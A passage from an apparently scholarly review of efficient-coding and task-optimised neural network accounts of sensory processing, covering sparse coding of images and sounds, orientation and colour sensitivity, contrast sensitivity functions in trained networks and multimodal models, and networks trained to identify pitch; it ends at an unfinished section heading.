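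The two objectives are more similar than their formulas suggest, because choosing that S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the independent outputs are sparse. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged that an algorithm without this assumption would find a few components that are not sparse. The match between their results and Olshausen and Field's is therefore weaker evidence than a match between results from two unrelated objectives would be.

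### The same approach to sound

Neither objective is specific to vision, so the same explanation should work for hearing. Each fibre of the auditory nerve responds to a band of frequencies around a preferred one, and fibres that prefer higher frequencies have wider bands. A filter with a narrower band has to collect sound over a longer time, so bandwidth reflects a compromise between precision in frequency and precision in time.

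Michael Lewicki's *Efficient coding of natural sounds* (2002) applied independent component analysis to short stretches of sound. The best filters for animal calls, which often hold a pitch, were long and had narrow bands. The best filters for environmental sounds, such as cracking twigs, were brief and had bands that widened in proportion to their preferred frequency. Neither set matched the cat's auditory nerve, but filters trained on a mixture of both types of sound did, as did filters trained on American English speech.

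Lewicki's method cut the sound into blocks of fixed length, which can split a click or the start of a word between two blocks. In 2004, Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, removed the blocks. They described a sound as a sum of brief waveforms, called kernels, each of which can start at any moment:

*x*(*t*) = Σₘ Σᵢ *s*ᵢᵐ φₘ(*t* − τᵢᵐ) + noise.

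Here φₘ is a kernel, and τᵢᵐ and *s*ᵢᵐ are the time and strength of its *i*th use. Each use represents a small burst of spikes in the auditory nerve. To encode a sound, the algorithm finds the kernel and time that best match it, subtracts that contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until the best match falls below a threshold. The algorithm then updates the kernels by essentially the same rule that Olshausen and Field used for their features.

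Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise and trained them on recorded English sentences. The kernels became waves that start abruptly and fade gradually. Physiologists had estimated the corresponding waveforms for cat auditory nerve fibres from the sounds that tend to precede a spike. Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar fibre for each kernel and aligned the waves by hand. The correlation was above 0.8 for 25 of the kernels and above 0.5 for the other five. So every kernel resembles some fibre, but the cat could still have many fibres that resemble no kernel. It therefore matters that, across the whole set, the kernels' bandwidth increased with preferred frequency in the same way as in a large sample of fibres.

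At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, the learned code also compressed speech more efficiently than standard Fourier or wavelet codes, reproducing it with about twice the fidelity. Above 60 kilobits per second, the standard codes did much better, perhaps because the learned kernels had not adapted to very quiet sounds.

In 2006 Smith and Lewicki extended the result to natural sounds, combining animal calls with brief noises such as crunching leaves and steady ones such as rain. The combination again produced kernels like the cat's fibres, while calls alone or environmental sounds alone did not. But nobody knows the proportions in which the ancestors of cats heard these sounds, or how much each type mattered to them, so researchers have some freedom to choose a mixture that fits the data.

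Speech requires no such choice because it already combines sustained vowels with abrupt consonants. Mammalian ears are much older than language, so it is more plausible that speech adapted to the ear, as Smith and Lewicki suggested, than the reverse. If so, the match should hold in other languages too. Lewicki had used only American English, so Stilp and Assgari (2015) analysed 14 languages in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*. For a wide variety of them, the best filters again generally agreed with the tuning of the mammalian auditory nerve.

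### Learned filters and recorded cells

The first comparisons between learned filters and real V1 cells used averages and visual resemblance. Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf (1998) compared whole distributions, using independent components learned from a large set of natural images and recordings from simple cells in macaques. The distributions matched well for the length of the receptive fields, the ratio of length to width, and selectivity for orientation and spatial frequency. They differed in scale, because the stripes that simple cells respond to best range from broad to fine across cells, while nearly all the learned filters responded best to stripes close to the finest that the pixels could represent.

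Bell and Sejnowski had noticed the same problem. Small filters cover little of a patch, so it takes many of them to cover all of it. When Bell and Sejnowski trained on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, their filters also covered a range of scales, so at least part of the mismatch comes from how the images were prepared. They added that eye movements give V1 a very different sample of the world than randomly chosen patches do.

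Dario Ringach (2002) found a mismatch in shape that is harder to attribute to the images. He measured the receptive fields of macaque simple cells and compared them with the predictions of both theories. The learned filters had too many alternating light and dark stripes. Both algorithms reproduced the cells that textbooks usually show but missed a type that is common in monkeys, whose field is a blob with little preference for any orientation.

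Later models corrected this without giving up sparseness. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer (2007) limited how many units could be active at once, whereas Olshausen and Field had penalised the total amount of activity, and obtained both the blobs and the edge detectors. Another group built a network of spiking model neurons in which each connection changed using only signals available at that connection, as a real synapse has to. It also produced the full variety of shapes. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) had examined a further possibility, using more units than the image strictly needs. This is realistic because V1 has more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres.

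"Sparse" can mean several things, and these corrections came after Ringach's measurements had given researchers a reason to prefer the meaning that produced blobs. The fit shows that a sparse code can account for the simple cells of V1, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the measurements would have been.

### Prediction and classification

Sparse coding of photographs also leaves out time. Olshausen and Field named the preference of many simple cells for one direction of movement as something their model could not yet explain. Yosef Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, proposed that sensory neurons represent the features of the recent past that best predict what comes next. They trained networks with a single layer of hidden units on clips of natural video or sound. In simplified form the objective was

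*E* = Σ (next input − predicted input)² + λ Σ |*w*|,

where the second term keeps the connections weak and few. The networks never had to reconstruct what they had already received.

The hidden units developed localised, oriented fields like those of V1 when trained on video. Training on sound produced fields like those of the primary auditory cortex, which lies several stages beyond the auditory nerve. The most informative match was in how the fields weighted input over time. Cortical neurons respond mainly to the latest input. Training a network to predict the next frame favours this pattern because the latest frames are usually the best guide to the next one, whereas training it to reconstruct a clip gives errors in every frame equal weight. When Singer and colleagues trained a sparse code on the same clips, its features were spread across the whole period. They also found that the better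 a network predicted, the more its fields resembled those in the brain.

Oriented filters also emerge in networks trained to classify objects. They appeared in the layer representing V1 in Lindsey and colleagues' classification networks and, earlier, in the first layer of AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 to name the objects in more than a million photographs. Oriented filters are evidence that V1 is adapted to natural images. But since objectives as different as reconstruction, independence, prediction and classification all produce them, we can't infer from the filters alone which objective, if any, explains the adaptation. Distinguishing between the objectives requires finer measurements, such as the time course of the receptive fields.

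### Why people see some orientations better than others

People notice a small tilt away from vertical or horizontal more easily than the same tilt away from a diagonal. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common in natural scenes. The usual explanation is efficient coding, in which the visual system devotes most of its limited capacity to the orientations it encounters most often.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found the same pattern in networks that had no obvious shortage of capacity. They examined two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a design that largely does without convolution. All three had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers showed them striped patches and measured how much each layer's activity changed when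 the stripes turned slightly:

*D*(θ) = Σ (∂*y*ᵢ/∂θ)²,

where θ is the angle and *y*ᵢ is the activity of a unit. In all three, this sensitivity was highest near vertical and horizontal, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.

The pattern was absent before training, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it. After Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, the networks were more sensitive to diagonal orientations and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal ones. Some of the original preference remained, however, and the researchers traced at least part of it to the square grid on which some networks combine neighbouring units. The effect therefore comes partly from the architecture, but tests of the ordinary network alone would have suggested that it came from the images.

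Colour provided a cleaner test, because a grid of pixels does not bias a network toward particular hues. The network was more sensitive to hues that were more common in the photographs, and its sensitivity peaked at roughly the same hues as people's. Shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour circle shifted the network's sensitivity accordingly.

These networks add no noise when they respond, and their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in gradient descent itself. They analysed a linear network that reconstructs images, for which the perfect solution is to copy every pixel. Training strengthens the most variable patterns first. Take two patterns, a strong one with a typical size of 2 and a weak one with a typical size of 1, and give each a weight *w* that starts at 0 and should reach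 1. The squared error is 4(1 − *w*)² for the strong pattern and (1 − *w*)² for the weak one. With a step size *η* of 0.05, the weights grow as follows:

| Training steps | Weight of the strong pattern | Weight of the weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If training stops after three steps, the network is much more sensitive to the strong pattern than to the weak one, although it has the capacity to represent both. In natural images, the strong patterns are the broad ones, so the network learns coarse detail before fine detail. Benjamin and colleagues' model could detect steadily finer stripes as it trained, much as children can as they grow.

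Common features are often useful too, so the researchers separated frequency from usefulness. They trained a small network to report the orientation of stripes, made some orientations more common than others, and deleted a larger share of the correct answers for the common ones, so that the training data contained the same total information about every orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. The task also mattered, because the network did not learn a feature that carried no information about the answer, however often it appeared.

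The table also shows this account's weakness, since the difference fades as training continues. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, object that without a bottleneck or a similar constraint, the efficient code disappears once training is complete. Their network had to compress each striped patch into five numbers. Its sensitivity peaked at the common orientations, and when they added noise to its input or to those five numbers, it made errors in the same directions as people do. Benjamin and colleagues had anticipated the objection, suggesting that learning about one feature may slow down once others are good enough for the task, so people might never reach the stage of training at the end of the table.

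Both explanations tie sensitivity to how common an orientation is. In the experiments where people judged which of two striped patches was more diagonal, Schaffner and colleagues kept the frequencies fixed and changed the rewards. Suppose an orientation has frequency *f* and a person represents it with precision *p*, with the total precision fixed. The chance of meeting two similar orientations is proportional to *f*², and the range within which people confuse them is proportional to 1/*p*. If all mistakes cost the same, the best code minimises the total of *f*²/*p*, which makes *p* proportional to *f*. If the cost of a mistake grows with the difference between the two patches, the best code minimises the total of *f*²/*p*², which makes *p* proportional to *f* to the power 2/3. The most common orientation in the experiment was 3.4 times as frequent as the rarest, so it should receive 3.4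 times the precision in the first case but only 2.2 times in the second.

In the first experiment, 25 people trained under both payment schemes on different days. Schaffner and colleagues described each person's code with two numbers, *k* for overall capacity and *q* for how much more precisely the code represented common orientations than rare ones. Under graded payment, *q* fell by 0.29 during training, while *k* stayed the same. By the end, *q* was 0.38 lower than under equal payment. Practice or extra effort for more money therefore could not alone explain the change.

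The change could still have been in how people made decisions rather than in what they saw. To check, the researchers had participants turn a patch to match one they had just seen, before and after the training, which didn't require choosing between two patches. After graded payment, the matches became more consistent for diagonals relative to vertical and horizontal. In a second experiment, 61 people trained with patches in only two of four places on the screen, and those who received graded payment showed this change only in the trained places. Early visual areas keep a map of where things are, so this result suggests that the change happened there. The statistical support for these matching results is modest, with p-values around 0.04.

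Schaffner and colleagues used artificial networks to show why a change early in processing would be useful. They trained a network with a narrow encoding stage under equal payment, froze that stage, and retrained the later layers under graded payment. However large they made the later layers, the network earned less than one trained under graded payment from the start, because the frozen stage had already discarded information the later layers needed. When they allowed the encoding stage to change, the network earned as much as the other one.

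Limited capacity explains the human results somewhat better than unfinished learning does. If people had not learned enough about diagonals, training could have improved their diagonal matches without making other matches worse. But matches near vertical and horizontal appeared to become slightly less consistent as those near the diagonal improved, although the statistical test covered only the difference between the two. How common an orientation is still mattered, since people remained more accurate near vertical and horizontal even when diagonal matches were rewarded most. A few hundred trials can show how an adult's code shifts, but the original preference had a lifetime to form, and unfinished learning may have contributed to it in childhood.

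## Contrast sensitivity: do low-level or high-level tasks explain it?

How well people see a striped pattern depends on the width and orientation of its stripes. To measure this, a researcher shows two images, one uniform and one with faint stripes, and asks which is striped. The lowest contrast at which people answer reliably is their threshold, and their sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. Someone who needs a contrast of 0.5 per cent has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots sensitivity against spatial frequency, in cycles per degree. A cycle is one light and one dark stripe, and a degree is roughly half the width of a thumb at arm's length.

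The human CSF for light and dark stripes is band-pass, meaning it is highest at middle frequencies and falls on both sides. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on the brightness of the pattern and other conditions. At high frequencies, the optics of the eye blur the stripes before they reach the receptors, which is why the small print on a billboard disappears at a distance. At low frequencies, inhibition between neighbouring cells weakens the response, so gradual changes in lighting have less effect on what people see.

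When stripes differ in colour but not in brightness, such as red and green ones, the CSF is instead low-pass, meaning that sensitivity is high for broad stripes and falls as they become finer. A model of human contrast sensitivity therefore has to reproduce three curves, a band-pass one for light and dark and two low-pass ones for red-green and yellow-blue.

The CSF describes only patterns that people can barely see. Georgeson and Sullivan showed in 1975 that once contrast is well above threshold, people perceive stripes of equal contrast as about equally strong, however fine they are. This effect, called contrast constancy, helps objects look the same from near and far.

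One possible explanation of the CSF is that early vision filters images to remove the eye's own blur and noise, which is a low-level task because it concerns the image itself. This idea is close to Atick and Redlich's theory of the retina. Another is that the frequencies people see best may be the most useful ones for recognising objects, which is a high-level task because it concerns what the image shows.

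### Correcting the eye's blur and noise

Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, trained small convolutional autoencoders on several low-level tasks. One task was to restore images degraded by the blur of the eye's optics and the noise of its receptors. Another was to compensate for coloured light. A third was only to reconstruct the image after passing it through a bottleneck.

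An autoencoder's output is itself an image, so one can put in stripes of frequency *f* and measure how strong they are when they come out:

CSF(*f*) = amplitude of the stripes in the output / amplitude of the stripes in the input.

The networks that learned to remove blur and noise developed human-like contrast sensitivity curves for both brightness and colour. The best network's curves differed from the human ones by 11 per cent of the maximum sensitivity. Networks that learned only to compensate for coloured light, or only to reconstruct images through a bottleneck, did not develop human-like curves.

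A simple calculation shows why the task could matter so much. Suppose the eye's optics reduce the contrast at frequency *f* to a fraction *H*(*f*), and the receptors then add noise of power *N*. If *S*(*f*) is the power of the original image, the linear filter that restores it with the least squared error has the gain

*K*(*f*) = *H*(*f*)*S*(*f*) / (*H*(*f*)²*S*(*f*) + *N*).

The gain is 1/*H*(*f*) where noise is negligible, so the filter amplifies the frequencies that the optics weakened, but it approaches zero where noise dominates. The table uses *S*(*f*) = 1/*f*² for brightness, with *N* = 0.005 and values of *H* chosen only for illustration. The last column uses a tenth of the power because colour differences in natural scenes are usually weaker than brightness differences.

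| Frequency | Contrast left after blur, *H* | Gain for brightness | Gain for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The same formula gives a band-pass curve for brightness and a low-pass curve for colour. The other tasks do not require these shapes. A network can copy a clean image with a gain of 1 at every frequency, and if a bottleneck makes it lose fine detail, it still does not need to weaken broad stripes. Correcting for coloured light means changing the balance of colours by the same amount at all frequencies.

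The gains in the table apply to an image that has already passed through the lens. Researchers measure a person's CSF with stripes in front of the eye, so it includes the lens's blur. A fair comparison has to include this blur for both the network and the person, or exclude it for both.

### Better at the task, less like people

If people have their CSF because it is a good way to remove blur and noise, networks that remove them better should have more human-like CSFs. But Li and colleagues found that deeper networks removed blur and noise better than shallow ones and had less human-like CSFs.

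This result undermines the idea that the task alone explains the human-like curve. That explanation assumes that different learners trained on the same task reach the same solution, but these networks reached several, and the solutions that performed better were less human-like. The human-like curve came from the task combined with a limit on the network's depth.

One defence of the explanation is that the retina also has few layers of neurons before the optic nerve, so limited depth would be a biological constraint, like noise or a small number of fibres. That is reasonable, but the explanation then needs independent evidence about the right depth, because otherwise researchers could choose the depth that fits.

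The deeper networks may also differ from people less than their curves suggest. A linear network processes stripes the same way whether they appear alone or in a photograph, so its gain at each frequency describes it completely. A deep network can process the two cases differently. It wasn't trained on stripes against a plain background, so its response to them may poorly predict how it restores photographs.

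A purely linear network is also too simple to match human vision, because its gain is the same at every contrast, whereas people's response to stripes grows more and more slowly as contrast increases. Vila-Tomás and colleagues point out that the shallow nonlinear autoencoders from the 2022 study show the same saturation as people. The autoencoders' CSFs also depended on the light in their training images. Training under reddish light weakened the red-tuned channel relative to the blue-tuned one, and bluish light had the opposite effect, much as human colour vision adapts to the prevailing light.

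Vila-Tomás and colleagues see the effect of depth as a reason to doubt that one can study Marr's computational level separately from the procedures that carry out the computation. They draw the same conclusion from colour illusions in autoencoders of this kind.

### Object recognition can produce the curve too

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, compared many more tasks. They took 240 networks that had already learned tasks such as removing noise, detecting edges or recognising objects, and tested them in a way that resembles an experiment with people:

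1. They froze the network, so that its weights could no longer change, and took the activity of one of its layers as a description of each image.
2. They trained a linear classifier on these descriptions. It received two natural images and had to pick the one with the higher contrast.
3. They then gave the classifier two new images, only one of which contained a grating (a pattern of regular stripes), and recorded how often it picked the right one at each contrast and frequency. This gave the network's thresholds, and so its CSF.

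The networks showed the main features of the human CSF, with an inverted U for brightness and two low-pass curves for colour. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise or autoencoding, fitted the human curves best, but human-like curves also appeared in networks trained on edge detection and object recognition. Every architecture produced these curves, some in early layers and others in middle or final layers. Akbarinia and colleagues concluded that purposeful processing of the natural world shapes the CSF, and that all levels of the visual system may contribute to it.

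On this evidence, removing blur and noise is a good explanation of the contrast sensitivity curve, but not the only possible one. A visual system that evolved mainly to recognise objects might have acquired much the same curve, though the ranking of the tasks still favours low-level ones.

The two studies also disagree about autoencoding. It was among the best tasks in the larger study, but Li and colleagues found no human-like curve in networks that only reconstructed images. The disagreement could come from differences between the networks or from the classifier.

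### The read-out problem

A network trained to name objects has no output for whether faint stripes are visible, so the researcher has to add a read-out. Vila-Tomás and colleagues warn that the read-out itself may produce the human-like result. All the information that the brain uses for vision is already present in the retina, so a complex enough read-out could extract a human-like answer from a model of the retina alone, even though the retina is not a good model of the rest of the brain.

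Even very simple read-outs can disagree. Imagine a layer with four units. Broad stripes change the activity of every unit by 1, while fine stripes change one unit by 2 and leave the others unaffected. Three common ways of summarising the change give three different answers:

| Read-out | Broad stripes | Fine stripes | More sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 4 | 2 | broad stripes |
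| Euclidean distance | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Largest change | 1 | 2 | fine stripes |

All three rows use the same network. Physiologists have not settled which rule for adding up responses is most realistic, and vision scientists argued about this long before they had deep networks.

A trained classifier has more freedom than any of these rules because it learns a weight for every unit. In the study of 240 networks, it learned those weights by comparing the contrast of natural images, in which some frequencies are much stronger than others. It could therefore have learned to rely on units that respond to certain frequencies, even if the network's own training had not favoured those frequencies. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to both this study and the autoencoder study, but it doesn't apply to the latter, because dividing the output's amplitude by the input's involves no classifier.

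The objection is limited because every network received the same kind of classifier, which was linear and trained without gratings. The classifier may have made all the curves more human-like, but this would not easily explain why networks trained to remove noise fitted better than those trained to recognise objects. The comparison between tasks is therefore stronger evidence than the overall resemblance to people. Applying the same kind of classifier to an untrained network or to raw pixels could show what it contributes.

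### Testing encoders without a classifier

Cai and colleagues compared 45 existing models rather than training their own. Most were the image encoders of foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge datasets for use in many tasks. The models included DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels; OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with their captions; SAM, which learns to divide images into regions; and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

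Each encoder received a test image with a faint pattern and a reference image without it. If *F*ₜ and *F*ᵣ are the encoder's outputs for the two images, written as long lists of numbers, the read-out was the angle between them:

*S* = (1/π) arccos( *F*ₜ · *F*ᵣ / (|*F*ₜ| |*F*ᵣ|) ).

When the outputs point in the same direction, *S* is 0, and the encoder has in effect failed to detect the pattern. If an encoder detects patterns as people do, *S* should be the same for every pattern at the human threshold, whatever its frequency, and should rise steadily as contrast increases above it. The researchers took 20 points along the human threshold curve and tested ten contrasts around each, from half to twice the threshold. They scored each encoder by the rank correlation between *S* and contrast as a multiple of the threshold, where 1 is a perfect score.

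No encoder followed the human curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were roughly band-pass, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a later version of SAM, responded irregularly across frequencies. The encoders' sensitivity to colour generally did not shift towards broad stripes as it does in people.

The results were much better for masking. A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, called a mask, of similar frequency and orientation, and the threshold for seeing it rises with the mask's contrast. The table compares the best encoder on each test with raw pixels, the researchers' baseline, and with ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure explicitly based on human vision. Higher scores are better on the first three tests. The last column gives the error in matching the apparent contrast of clearly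 visible stripes, so lower is better.

| | Faint light-dark stripes | Stripes masked by stripes | Stripes masked by noise | Contrast-matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Best encoder | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

On faint stripes, only nine encoders did better than raw pixels. But ColorVideoVDP did not do much better than raw pixels, so a low score on this test is not strong evidence that an encoder is unlike people. On masking, both versions of DINOv2 did best and clearly beat both baselines. Training must have contributed something there, although most SAM encoders and many others did worse than raw pixels.

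Cai and colleagues also count partial contrast constancy among the similarities between DINOv2 and people. This is less impressive than it sounds, because raw pixels treat all frequencies alike and so come close to constancy without any learning. Only one encoder had a smaller error than raw pixels.

Natural images may explain why the networks did better on masking than on detection. They are full of textures on top of other textures, but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a uniform background. Ordinary image files make such patterns even rarer because they store brightness in 256 steps, and one step is often larger than the smallest difference people can detect. The researchers had to modify the encoders to accept finer values before they could run the tests. These networks also lacked the limits that the human lens and receptors place on visual input, whereas the successful autoencoders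 learned to correct for those limits.

Stable Diffusion's encoder is a useful test of the low-level explanation because it belongs to an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct images. One version had the highest scores of all the encoders for red-green and yellow-violet stripes, at 0.84 and 0.81, but scored only 0.35 for light and dark stripes. Another version did badly on all three. A low-level task is evidently not enough to produce human-like curves, which agrees with the finding that reconstruction through a bottleneck does not produce them. This suggests that correcting blur and noise matters more than low-level training in general.

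Cai and colleagues avoided using a classifier, but their read-out was still not neutral. They tried several measures of distance and kept the angle because its results agreed best with human data. They also had to decide how many pixels correspond to a degree of the visual field, and a different choice would have moved every encoder's curve along the frequency axis. They acknowledge that tests like theirs can reveal only correlations, not the causes of a good or bad match.

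### Asking the network in words

Multimodal language models accept images and reply in text, so a researcher can simply ask them whether they detect a pattern. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with eight open models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The images contained random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies, and each question required a yes or a no. For each frequency, the researchers fitted the proportion of "yes" answers at contrast *c* with the curve

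*P*(*c*) = 1 − exp(−(*c*/α)^β),

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold was the contrast at which *P* reached one half. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, for example, it is 0.083, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 12.

No model matched both the shape and the height of the human CSF. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86 between its curve and the human one, but its root-mean-square error in sensitivity was 132. LLaVA-1.5 came closest in height, with an error of 110, but its correlation was only 0.54. The larger Qwen model had a correlation of only 0.31, so size did not reliably help, at least within this small range of sizes.

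The wording of the question also affected the answers. The researchers used 25 versions, replacing "pattern" with words such as "texture" or "structure", adding words such as "visible", or changing the word order. LLaVA-1.5 answered fairly consistently across them, while the InternVL2.5 models often gave different answers about the same image.

Part of this instability may come from asking yes-or-no questions. A model that tends to answer "yes" will appear more sensitive, and the fitted curve assumes that it never answers "yes" to a blank image (*P*(0) = 0). Choosing between two images, as people do in many experiments, largely removes this bias. The contrasts also rose in steps of about 0.5 per cent, which is close to the lowest contrast that people can detect at the frequencies they see best, so the test was too coarse to measure human-level sensitivity.

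The measured curves indicated which frequencies mattered most when two InternVL3 models classified photographs. The researchers removed one band of frequencies from the photographs or added noise to that band, always changing the pixels by the same overall amount. Accuracy fell most when they altered the frequencies to which the model had seemed most sensitive. This links contrast sensitivity to object recognition within a trained model, but it does not show that learning to recognise objects created the curve.

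### A model built by hand

A network could match the CSF by accident and still process images differently from a person. Vila-Tomás and colleagues therefore assembled a test of ten properties of early vision. It includes the CSFs for brightness and colour, sensitivity to different wavelengths, the shapes of receptive fields, the saturation of responses, and masking by patterns of different strength, frequency and orientation. For curves with standard human measurements, the score is the correlation with those measurements. For the others, it depends on whether the curves are in the right order, such as a lower response under a stronger mask.

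They compared three models:

- BioMultiLayer is a cascade of four stages that vision scientists designed by hand, with parameters taken from physiology or adjusted to human judgements.
- PerceptNet is a network trained to predict how strongly people notice distortions in images.
- Bio-U-Net has the same encoder as PerceptNet, but its training task was to assign every pixel of an image to a category, such as road or car.

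All three use divisive normalisation, in which the activity of other units reduces a unit's response. This single operation can produce both saturation and masking. In a simple version, a unit's response to a pattern of contrast *c* under a mask of contrast *m* is *c*/(0.1 + *c* + *m*). Without a mask, contrasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give responses of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80, so the response saturates. A mask of contrast 0.3 reduces the response to a contrast of 0.1 from 0.50 to 0.20.

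BioMultiLayer had the highest average score, 0.68. The two trained networks, PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net, scored 0.26 and 0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. BioMultiLayer's CSF for brightness peaked at about 4 cycles per degree, and its colour curves were low-pass. PerceptNet had a band-pass curve for brightness, but its colour curves were band-pass too, and it responded more strongly to yellow-blue patterns than to light and dark ones. Bio-U-Net's sensitivity to light and dark patterns kept rising with frequency, unlike a person's. It showed the right masking for patterns of 3 cycles per degree but the wrong masking for patterns of 12, so having the right kind of operation was not enough to reproduce human masking.

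The test did not compare the explanations fairly. BioMultiLayer's designers built some of the tested properties into it and set its parameters using human data, and one of them, Jesús Malo, is also an author of the test. Its success confirms that classical vision science describes early vision well, but does not explain why early vision is like that. PerceptNet was also trained on human judgements. Only Bio-U-Net is a task-optimised network, so the evidence about tasks comes from one network that learned one task and did not become human-like.

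These results also depended on which layer was read out. In BioMultiLayer, the response to different wavelengths was human-like in the first layer but not in the last, while the response to brightness on different backgrounds was more human-like in the last layer. The average score also depends on which properties it includes.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues suspect that no single task accounts for early vision. Maximising information can produce oriented receptive fields, and removing blur and noise can add centre-surround fields and a suitable CSF. Dividing an image into objects may then encourage responses to adjust to surrounding contrast. The training images matter too. Networks without divisive normalisation learned to enhance weak contrast to some extent when trained partly on scenes in thick fog, whereas Bio-U-Net was trained only on images from clear days.

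## Hearing: retraining networks with altered ears and altered worlds

Most of the networks in the contrast sensitivity studies differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Hearing researchers have relied more on controlled retraining, in which they change one aspect of the simulated ear or the training sounds at a time. Much of this work comes from Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT.

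### Two kinds of evidence about pitch

When someone sings a steady note, the sound wave repeats many times a second. The number of repetitions per second is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which people perceive roughly as pitch. A wave that repeats 200 times a second has energy at 200 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and at multiples such as 400, 600 and 800 Hz. These components are called harmonics and are numbered from 1, starting with the lowest. People still hear a pitch of 200 Hz if the first harmonic is missing, because the remaining harmonics together still repeat every 5 milliseconds.

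The auditory nerve carries information about F0 both in which fibres fire (place) and in when they fire (time). A fibre's preferred frequency depends on where it joins the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, so separate harmonics can excite separate groups of fibres, but only if they are low-numbered. The harmonics of our note are always 200 Hz apart, but the band of frequencies each fibre responds to, called its filter, widens from roughly 70 Hz near the second harmonic to roughly 350 Hz near the fifteenth. High-numbered harmonics therefore fall within the same filters and don't produce separate peaks of activity.

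Spike timing provides the other kind of information. Fibres tend to fire at a particular point in the wave's cycle, an effect called phase locking. In mammals, this works up to about 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. The spikes follow a single harmonic if the filter passes only one, but if it passes several, their sum grows and shrinks 200 times a second and the spikes follow this slower rhythm.

People tell two pitches apart more accurately when the sounds include low-numbered harmonics. The traditional explanation is that the cochlea can separate only those harmonics. Testing this explanation directly would require narrowing the filters in a person's ear, or removing phase locking, and letting the person grow up with the altered ear.

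### Training networks to name F0

Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to name the fundamental frequency (F0) of 50-millisecond clips of speech or musical instruments, with background noise from YouTube soundtracks. They made 2.1 million clips, using 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing. The networks chose among 700 classes between 80 and 1,000 Hz, each a sixteenth of a semitone (0.36 per cent) wide.

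The networks' input came from a detailed model of the ear, which turned each clip into the firing rates of 100 nerve fibres at 1,000 successive moments. These rates contained both place and timing information, and training determined how the networks used each.

Saddler and colleagues trained 400 randomly chosen convolutional architectures that differed in number of layers and in filter size and shape. The median error was well below 1 per cent, about the same as a skilled human listener's. Most wrong answers were either in a neighbouring class or a whole number of octaves away, as are most errors people make when matching pitches.

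The researchers then ran five classic listening experiments on the ten most accurate networks, using artificial tones that had not appeared in training.

| Test sound | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tones that start from a chosen harmonic | Discriminate F0 well only with low-numbered harmonics; scrambling the harmonics' phases hurts only without them | Same pattern, but accuracy drops at a lower harmonic number |
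| Even harmonics moved a quarter-cycle relative to odd ones, which doubles the peaks in the wave | Hear a pitch twice as high, but only with high-numbered harmonics | Same |
| All harmonics moved by the same number of hertz | Hear the pitch move in proportion, but only with low-numbered harmonics | Similar |
| One harmonic slightly mistuned | Hear a small change in pitch if it is a low-numbered harmonic | Same pattern, smaller changes |
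| "Transposed" tones, which deliver the timing of a low tone to a high-frequency place in the cochlea | Discriminate them worse than pure tones | Same |

Across all 400 networks, those that identified F0 more accurately also behaved more like people in four of the five experiments. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues had found the opposite for contrast sensitivity, where deeper autoencoders did the task better but resembled people less. The pitch result is what one would expect if human pitch perception is close to a good solution to the task. Some of the correlation may instead come from very shallow networks, which did the task badly and gave less human-like results. A network that can barely identify F0 is unlikely to show any orderly pattern.

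The exception was the experiment with transposed tones, where good and bad networks alike reproduced the human result. Saddler and colleagues suspect that natural sounds rarely produce the kind of nerve activity these tones do, so almost any network trained on natural sounds would handle the tones poorly. If so, passing that test is weak evidence of how a network works.

### Changing the ear

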